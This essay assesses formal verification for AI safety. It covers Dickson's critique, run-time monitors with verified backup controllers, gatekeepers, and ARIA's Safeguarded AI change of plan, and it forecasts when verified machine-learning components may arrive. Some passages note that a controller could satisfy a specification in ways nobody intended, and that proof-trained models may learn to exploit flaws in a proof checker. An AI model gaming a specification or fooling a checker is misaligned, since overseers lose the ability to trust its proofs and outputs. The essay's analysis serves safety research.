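Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that people can prove things about systems of symbols but not about the world. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had used a formal tool to check that bugs in the lander's software would not make it fail. They proved nothing about the physical descent, and a short circuit could still have stopped the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions to software. He also points out that no self-driving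 car comes with a proof that it won't crash, despite millions of dollars of investment and the risk to people's lives.

Many of the dangers people worry about most involve living things, which are harder to model than a lander. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, made of 2 billion atoms. Dickson thinks predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a whole human body, with about 36 trillion cells, over several years. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic said that such proposals require "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

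Even a perfect model needs accurate starting values. Google scientists have mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a map of a whole brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes.

Harm is also hard to define. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about borderline cases, and that whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. Developers could specify something easier to measure instead, but an AI system may then satisfy the measure without doing what people wanted. Even with the tank, a network could keep the level in range by switching the pump on and off every minute until it wore out, because the specification doesn't mention wear.

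Some objections are more general and less convincing. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), suggested that the next revision of physics could make a safety proof irrelevant, but new physics is unlikely to change everyday facts such as how fast a tank fills. NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI and, in the agency's view, supports continuous monitoring and updating. Gödel showed that any consistent, clearly stated set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Such limits rule out a method that settles every question, but people can still prove particular theorems about particular systems.

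### Which replies work

Dickson understood most advocates to be promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe, who now works on ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, replied that a specification can itself allow a small probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a system proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

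(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose ε is one in a million for each minute of the tank's operation. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the guarantee for a full year is only about 59%. To raise it to 99.9%, ε would have to be about one in 525 million. To support that figure by observation alone, at the usual 95% confidence, engineers would need about 3,000 years of records with no errors in the model. They could pool records from many tanks or widen the limits on w, but the guarantee would still depend on ε, which has to be measured.

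In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes banning artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people in every area, unless it comes with quantitative safety bounds. He compares this to how countries ban drugs that lack such bounds. But drug companies get their bounds from clinical trials rather than from proofs about the human body.

A better reply is to ask narrower questions. A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that nobody had proposed simulating a human body to check DNA. One actual proposal was a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. This requires a list of sequences and a reliable way to recognise them, which is far more feasible, although it doesn't protect against new pathogens. Similarly, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people can specify safety for a whole car, by requiring that it not hit anyone, even though they can't specify what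 a pedestrian looks like. The proof then needs an assumption about how often the cameras miss a pedestrian, which must also be measured.

Incomplete measurements are manageable for the tank. If the level sensor can be wrong by 0.1 metres, the network has to treat a reading of 7.9 metres as a possible level of 8 metres, which leaves it slightly less flexibility. No such margin would help with a brain, because nobody knows which of its details can safely be ignored.

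Conservative limits also work less well for people than for plants. Pipe size limits how much water a town can use, whatever its residents want, but nothing comparable limits what someone might do after reading a chatbot's answer. If the world model allows every possible reaction, almost no useful specification can be proved, but if it excludes some, it may be wrong. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, asked how anyone could soundly model human psychology in this way, and what share of valuable work would remain if people used AI only where proofs were possible. The 2024 paper contains no good answer to either question.

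Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so the world must be predictable enough to model. This doesn't follow, because the system's knowledge might be in a form that nobody can read or check. A safety proof also has to cover every plan the system might try, whereas the system needs only one working plan to be dangerous.

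Finally, a proof about a machine doesn't show that the actual machine matches the one described in the proof. Dickson thinks users would need continual physical inspections. ARIA also treats this as an open problem. Cryptographic methods such as FlashProve can link an answer to a particular model, but they can't show that the pump in the station behaves as the equation predicts.

### The older proofs had assumptions too

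Every proof about software that runs on a real computer depends on assumptions about the physical world. In August 2026 Proofcraft finished proving that seL4 protects confidentiality on 64-bit Arm processors, under a published list of assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken formally verified systems through the physics of their hardware. In some memory chips, for example, rapidly accessing one row of cells can change bits in the next row, an effect that ordinary models of memory leave out.

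For engineered equipment, these proofs differ from guaranteed safe AI only in degree. A chip maker designs each processor to follow its instruction set and throws away chips that don't work. Engineers can also test the model against the chip, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich did for xv6. The tank matches its model less closely, but someone chose its pipes and pump, and a few sensors can measure everything in the equation.

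Modelling people is a different kind of problem. Nobody built patients or voters to a specification, so there is no manual to translate into mathematics and no manufacturer to correct a discrepancy. People also change their behaviour in response to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, which would invalidate earlier safety measurements. This change would also invalidate a fixed world model.

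Rough models can still prevent many failures. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theoretical understanding later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Bridge engineers achieved this with estimates and safety margins. Dickson doesn't object to using formal models this way, only to calling the result a guarantee.

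### Letting a simple controller take over

Run-time assurance requires no proof about the learned controller. A monitor checks each action before it takes effect. If the action could take the system out of a region proved safe, a simple verified controller takes over.

The tank's backup controller could add 0.3 metres a minute when the level is below 5 metres, and 0.1 otherwise. Below 5 metres, the pump adds at least as much as the town uses, so the level can't fall, and it can rise by at most 0.2 metres a minute. At 5 metres or above, the level can't rise, and it can fall by at most 0.2 metres a minute. If the level starts in range, the backup therefore keeps it there, even if the sensor is wrong by up to 2.8 metres.

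Suppose the level is 7.8 metres and the network outputs a command to add 0.5 because electricity is cheap. The next level could be 8.2, so the monitor rejects the action and the backup adds 0.1 instead, which leaves the level between 7.6 and 7.8. The network can be any size, and engineers can retrain it without redoing the proof. However, the monitor needs either an accurate enough sensor or a margin for the sensor's errors.

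The monitor can also check the world model. If the level falls by more than 0.3 metres in a minute with the pump off, the town's use has exceeded its assumed limit. Such checks are useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee holds only while its assumptions do. A comment on the same defence of guaranteed safe AI misunderstood this when it praised monitoring but called it "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". But detecting a failed assumption may not be enough. If a burst main drains a metre a minute, the pump can't keep up at any setting.

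Some systems have no easy fallback. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off a car's controller while the car is moving isn't safe, so the backup has to bring the car to a safe stop. A chatbot has an easier fallback because it can refuse to answer, but its monitor would have to recognise harmful answers, and that requires a definition of harm that we don't have.

The best-known example in aviation is an automatic system that prevents pilots from flying into the ground by mistake. The US Air Force began installing it in F-16 fighters in 2014. The system continually predicts the path of an emergency climb and compares it with a terrain map. At the last moment when the climb would still work, it levels the wings, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. By the early 2020s the Air Force credited it with saving at least ten pilots. This is good evidence that a simple backup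 can rescue an aircraft from an unreliable controller, though the controller here was human and the evidence comes from flying, not from a machine-checked proof.

In 2020, Darren Cofer and colleagues applied the same idea to a neural network that used camera images to guide an aircraft along a taxiway. In their demonstration, the monitors and backup kept the aircraft safe despite defects in the network. But a demonstration can't establish how often such a system would fail in service.

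Aviation regulators have been cautious about learned components. Developers of aircraft software normally have to trace each piece of code to a requirement, which they can't do for a network's individual weights. In 2024 the FAA, the American regulator, published a roadmap that distinguishes networks whose weights stay fixed in service from those that keep learning, and favours gaining experience with low-risk uses first. Guidance that year from EASA, the European regulator, covered systems that assist people or work with them, but not more autonomous systems or any that keep learning in service. EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed AI rules for aviation in November 2025. ASTM International has had a standard for run-time assurance on uncrewed aircraft since 2017, but meeting it doesn't by itself get an aircraft certified.

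### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA launched its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme to test these ideas in industry, with Dalrymple as its first director. Under the original plan, published in early 2024, a "gatekeeper" would check an AI system's outputs against a world model and a specification before they took effect. ARIA hoped successful demonstrations would build agreement that people should use powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

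In late 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million grant for a team that would have developed machine learning for this work. Dalrymple gave the reasons in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. He had also thought ARIA would probably reject all the applicants. ARIA redirected the money to tools for modelling and proof.

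ARIA then dropped its planned second call for applications in which AI would control physical equipment or processes. It said that rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper protects the public only if people can't get an equally powerful model without one. By May 2026 ARIA also considered international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple as its director, and he became its technical adviser.

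The programme's applications now focus on cybersecurity. In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for AI-assisted proofs about security-critical software. The main precedent is the HACMS vehicles of Fisher, who is now ARIA's chief executive. ARIA argues that defenders can win in "pure cyber", where attackers can only send bits to a system, because the possible behaviours of code are bounded. If people can specify the safe behaviours and prove that the code never does anything else, attackers will have no vulnerabilities to find. The call excludes attacks that trick employees, exploit wrong settings, compromise suppliers or measure physical signals. The remaining attacks account for an estimated 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. Besides Keystone, ARIA funds projects that range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones.

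ARIA gave strategic reasons for changing course, and the change came before most of the industrial applications could show whether their world models were good enough. It is therefore not evidence that such proofs fail. But ARIA has moved to the area where its critics already expected formal verification to succeed. Dickson recommends verifying the code of AI systems that may soon run power plants and water treatment works. Hatfield-Dodds also broadly supports verified software, though he doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

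ARIA is letting its existing industrial projects finish, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains. It also still funds theory for physical systems, as its *Funded projects* shows. Some of this research is on certificates, which are formulas that are hard to find but easy to check. For the tank's backup controller, the distance between the water level and 5 metres is a certificate. Whenever that distance is 0.2 metres or more, it doesn't increase, so a tank that starts in range stays in range. ARIA hopes researchers can train neural networks to find certificates for systems such as power grids, where writing one by hand would be hopeless.

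## When might comparable guarantees for machine learning arrive?

Some guarantees about machine learning could arrive before 2030, because the software around a model resembles systems that people have already verified. Nobody can give a date for guarantees about the general behaviour of language models, because nobody has a specification for it. Past forecasts are a reason for caution, since researchers predicted fairly well what they could prove but expected others to use the results much sooner than they did.

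### How earlier predictions turned out

In *The Verifying Compiler* (2003), Tony Hoare challenged computer scientists to build a compiler that proves a program correct before running it. He thought a challenge of this kind might take a thousand person-years, spread over ten years or more. He raised the ten years to fifteen or more in his 2004 slides, also titled *The Verifying Compiler*. In *The Verifying Compiler, a Grand Challenge for Computing Research* (2005), he hoped to succeed within fifty years of Jim King's original proposal, which left fifteen years.

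Hoare's test required a verifying compiler to be a standard tool in some widely used programming toolset. Researchers also had to have tried it on millions of lines of open-source software and removed thousands of errors. Nobody had met this test by 2020. The no-crash proofs for 123 libraries in 2026 come close to the second requirement, but they exposed hundreds of bugs rather than thousands, and most programmers still have no verifying compiler. Experts can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. Hoare's paper also lists a Go program of professional standard as "too difficult", but a program beat one of the world's best players in 2016.

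Hoare, Misra and colleagues (2007), in *The Verified Software Initiative*, set three goals for the next fifteen years, so they came due in 2022:

- A comprehensive theory of programming. Researchers made a lot of progress, for example on programs that run on several cores, but did not finish.
- A coherent set of tools that scales to industrial software. This failed. CompCert, seL4 and HACL* each used a different proof assistant or language. The manifesto had named this as its main scientific risk, since one tool might never suit every kind of program.
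- Realistic verified programs that could replace unverified ones and stay verified as they changed. This succeeded, and those same three systems are the evidence.

The manifesto also predicted that verification would become mainstream in that time. It hadn't by December 2025, when Kleppmann described it in *Prediction* (2025) as uncommon even among engineers who write software for aircraft and medical devices.

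Forecasts about AI have been more accurate. In August 2024 Ben Goldhaber and Steve Omohundro published an essay called *Provably Safe AI*, a title Tegmark later used for a talk. They reported that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with doctorates in about two years, which was right. They also suggested that in two years an AI tool might produce a verified implementation of an industrial control system in an afternoon. That was too optimistic for anything large, since the xv6 proof took 102 days. Their hopeful scenario for 2025, in which the world's software vulnerabilities rapidly disappear, was wrong. Tegmark and Omohundro had written in 2023 that provably safe artificial general intelligence would "soon be technically feasible", but that forecast can't be scored because they gave no date.

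In the 2024 essay, Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against $1,000 that it would not happen. He wins if nobody has produced a verified design and made at least three copies by the end of 2026. If somebody does, experts have until the end of 2027 to try to pick it. Nobody seems to have announced such a lock, so he will probably win. He also offered to bet that nobody would formally specify the popular machine learning methods with useful bounds, partly because GPUs give varying results. Vosti, the verified serving engine, has since removed much of that variation, which weakens his reason, but nobody has completed the specification.

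Other forecasts are not due yet. Kleppmann predicts that AI will make verification mainstream "in the foreseeable future", with proof writing fully automated in a few years. He expects habits to then replace technology as the main obstacle. In May 2026, traders in a small Manifold prediction market, *Will formal verification become "mainstream" before 2031?*, put the chance at 17%. Under the market's rules, verification is mainstream only if a language built for it enters the top ten of a popularity index, which is a poor measure because the largest AI-written proofs so far are about programs in C. In October 2024, forecasters on Metaculus' *AI verification of math proofs by 2030* gave an 85% chance that AI will be able to formalise arbitrary published proofs before 2030. AI's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests they were not overconfident.

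### Three parts of the wait

A rough model splits the wait for a first verification into three terms:

A = S + B + P

A is the date of the first verification and S is the date when the specification settles. B is the number of years until the semantics and tools are ready and somebody starts, and P is the number of years the proof takes.

| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| S | 1993, with L4 | 2019, with the RISC-V version |
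| B | 11 years, until the project began in 2004 | About 7 years, until the project began in 2026 |
| P | 5 years | 102 days |
| A | 2009 | 2026 |

AI has clearly cut P, which was about 18 times shorter for xv6. Kleppmann calculates that seL4 took half a person-day per line of code. xv6 took about 15 minutes per line, assuming that both researchers worked on it full time.

AI has also cut part of B. seL4's reusable tools took 9 person-years, whereas Kaashoek and Zeldovich built their framework within the 102 days, though they could use an existing semantics for the processor. AI did not shorten S, because the kernel and its system calls already existed.

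If the seL4 team could have proved things this fast in 2004, the lag would have fallen from 16 years to a little over 11. Faster proof therefore helps much less when the specification or the semantics is missing. The terms can also overlap, as they did for ML-KEM.

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* assumes that proof effort grows with the square of the code's length, and guesses that AI will make proofs 3 to 10 times faster over the next few years. Since seL4 took 20 person-years for roughly 10,000 lines, the quadratic rule gives 8.9 person-years for a kernel of xv6's size. The researchers needed at most 0.56, so the speed-up was about 16-fold, although some of it came from non-AI tools.

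Even at that speed, the rule gives about 126 person-years for 100,000 lines and about 20 million person-years for Linux, which has some 40 million lines. A serving engine like Vosti, with 14,000 lines, would need only about 2.5 person-years.

### Estimates for each layer

The date ranges below are the author's estimates, each meant to have about a 70% chance of containing the first verification. Where the specification has already settled, the sum starts from the end of 2026.

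| Guarantee | S | B, in years | P, in years | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving software gives each request the scores the model defines | Settled | 0.5–1.5 | 0.5–1 | 2027–2029 |
| A compiler for GPU kernels preserves their meaning, within a stated tolerance | Mostly settled | 1–4 | 0.5–2 | 2028–2032 |
| A small network follows a stated rule, including the rounding in the deployed program | Settled for chosen rules | 0.5–1.5 | Under 0.01 | 2027–2028 |
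| A learned controller with a verified backup keeps a machine within safe limits | Settled for some machines | 2–6, including official approval | Under 0.5 | 2028–2033 |
| A language model behaves acceptably in general | Not settled | Unknown | Unknown | No date can be given |

**Serving software.** Qin and colleagues have already done much of the work by proving their engine deterministic. To prove the scores correct too, someone has to define what each GPU operation should compute and how much rounding may change the result. Keystone, which is due to end in November 2027, has roughly this goal. The estimate assumes that most models keep using ordinary attention. It covers only the engine and assumes that the compiler and the chip work correctly.

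**Compilers and GPU kernels.** CompCert shows that a compiler can be verified one pass at a time, so the proof itself should be manageable. But it would need a formal semantics for the chip's matrix units, which doesn't exist yet. The estimate assumes that Nvidia publishes one or that researchers reconstruct it by experiment, and it applies to a new compiler that performs well enough to use. The dominant compilers could easily remain unverified for decades, as GCC has.

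Tools can already prove rules about small networks, such as those of ACAS Xu, within minutes. The field still lacks proofs that cover the program's actual arithmetic and proofs that a separate program can check, but both look like ordinary engineering. The estimate assumes networks of up to a few million weights and rules that people can write down. There is no estimated date for the same kind of proof about a large language model, because the tools already struggle with tiny transformers.

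**Learned controllers.** The proof is the quickest step. Engineers must also measure how well their model fits the machine. Aircraft and other regulated machines then need official approval, which is why B is so long. The estimate assumes a machine whose state a few sensors can measure and that has a safe fallback, such as a pump or a small uncrewed aircraft, but not a car on public roads.

For language models in general, S has no known value, so the sum can't be calculated. Dalrymple and colleagues propose writing the missing specification and a model of the world, but nobody has done so for a system that talks to people.

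People can still prove limits on what a model can access. The xv6 theorem covers a sandbox, a restricted mode in which a user can run any program, even a malicious one. The kernel refuses the program's requests to open, create or delete files, and the theorem guarantees that the program cannot change any file except through access it was given at the start. A similar proof for a sandbox that holds an AI agent could arrive as early as 2027 or 2028, which is also an author's estimate. That proof would not cover the quality of the agent's advice, just as the xv6 theorem does not limit what a sandboxed program can print.

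All these dates are for first verification. Routine use could take much longer, for reasons unrelated to proof. The verified TLS library miTLS, for example, saw little use partly because programs written for OpenSSL would have had to be rewritten to call it. Model-serving software is easier to replace in this respect, because customers send text over a network and needn't know which engine processes it.

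### Why the dates could be earlier

The best reason to expect earlier dates is that AI can draft specifications and semantics as well as proofs. In the xv6 project, agents wrote about 85,000 lines of specifications for the kernel's functions, although the researchers designed the main abstractions. AI seems especially well suited to writing semantics for hardware, because an agent can run millions of small experiments on a real GPU and correct its model whenever its predictions differ from the results, without needing a person to notice each mistake.

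Progress on proofs has also been fast. Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* reports that the success rate of automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. When AI had to write both the program and the proof, it succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. But the AI was given the specification in these tests, so the results show that it can shorten P, but not whether it can shorten S.

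The same is true of *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), whose author directed a group of AI agents on evenings and weekends. Within weeks they had proved a theorem about a network design and sent a chip based on it to be manufactured. The theorem dated from 1990, so its statement had been available for 36 years. The paper's economic argument is more relevant to these forecasts. It argues that AI produces designs faster than people can check them, so machine-checked proof stops being an extra cost and becomes the only way to use the output. If that is right, far more companies will pay for proofs, and B will no longer include years in which nobody tries.

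If AI can write reliable semantics, B falls to months for compilers, and their range moves to 2027–2029. The range for serving software moves only to 2027–2028, because little of B is left to cut. The range for controllers moves to 2028–2031, since approval still takes time. General behaviour still has no date, because even if AI could write many formal definitions of harm, people would still have to agree on one.

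### Why they could be later, or never come

Machine learning may change too quickly for verification to keep up. This is the old objection of De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, and whether it holds depends on the kind of change. After each recompile of xv6, an agent repaired all the proofs within hours. A new kind of attention, however, needs a new invariant, and finding one could take months. If such changes arrived every year, each proof might be finished only after the engine it describes had been replaced.

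Chips are a harder case because manufacturers release a new generation about every two years. They also have little reason to publish exact rounding rules, which would limit what they can change in the next generation. If reconstructing a chip's semantics took four years, most data centres would have replaced the chip by the time the work was finished.

AI could also leave fewer people who can write good specifications. Donaldson suspects that if people turn to a language model whenever they get stuck, fewer will have deep expertise and many more will know just enough to be effective. The xv6 project depended on two people with deep expertise.

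The historical record gives a rough figure for this case. Transformers date from 2017, and the median wait in the earlier timeline was 17 years, which would put verified serving software in 2034. The table shows how far each argument would move the author's estimates:

| Guarantee | Earlier case | Main estimate | Later case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving software | 2027–2028 | 2027–2029 | 2030–2034 |
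| Compiler for GPU kernels | 2027–2029 | 2028–2032 | After 2035, or never |
| Small networks | 2027 | 2027–2028 | 2029–2030 |
| Learned controllers | 2028–2031 | 2028–2033 | After 2033 |
| General behaviour of language models | No date | No date | Never |

A later arrival is more plausible for compilers than for serving software, because a working proof of part of a serving engine already exists. There is a serious possibility that guarantees for general behaviour will never arrive, because people disagree about what they want, and more computing power does not resolve that disagreement.

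### Signs to watch

One sign is the reliability of the proof checkers that all these guarantees depend on. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* announces a $256 bet between two formal-methods specialists. One expects that within a year somebody will post an AI-written Lean proof that is wrong, passes the standard checking tool and fools experienced Lean programmers for at least 48 hours. He argues that companies train models by rewarding accepted proofs, which also rewards finding flaws in the checker. The other thinks Lean gives people too many ways to inspect a proof for one like this to fool them that long. Verified checkers would strengthen his case. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, told Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that two already exist and a third is coming soon. These checkers would not catch a theorem that states the wrong thing,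 which would also count in the bet.

The thresholds and effects below are again the author's estimates.

| Sign | Threshold | Effect on the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Verified serving software | By November 2027, a proof that an engine's scores are correct, at 90% or more of the speed of vLLM's ordinary mode | If met, serving software has arrived. If nobody has met it by the end of 2028, use the later case |
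| Chip semantics | A major manufacturer publishes exact rules for every matrix instruction on a current chip | Compilers move two years earlier |
| Proofs about large programs | Full functional correctness for 100,000 lines with under 10 person-years of human work, against the 126 that the square rule predicts | Compilers move to the earlier case |
| AI-written specifications | At least 90% agreement with the code of real systems, up from about 46% | Compilers and serving software move to the earlier case |
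| Network verifiers | The competition requires checkable proofs, and the winner solves 90% of the small vision transformer questions, up from 62% | Small networks move to 2027, and a date for larger transformers becomes worth estimating |
| Aviation approval | A regulator approves a learned flight controller partly on the strength of a machine-checked proof about its monitor | Controllers have arrived. If no application is under review by 2030, use the later case |
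| Checker failures | A false proof survives as the bet describes, or two independent checkers accept the same false theorem | Every range moves a year later while people rebuild the checkers |
| A definition of acceptable behaviour | Independent groups apply one formal definition to 1,000 new conversations and reach the same verdict on at least 990 | General behaviour gets a value for S, and a first estimate becomes possible |
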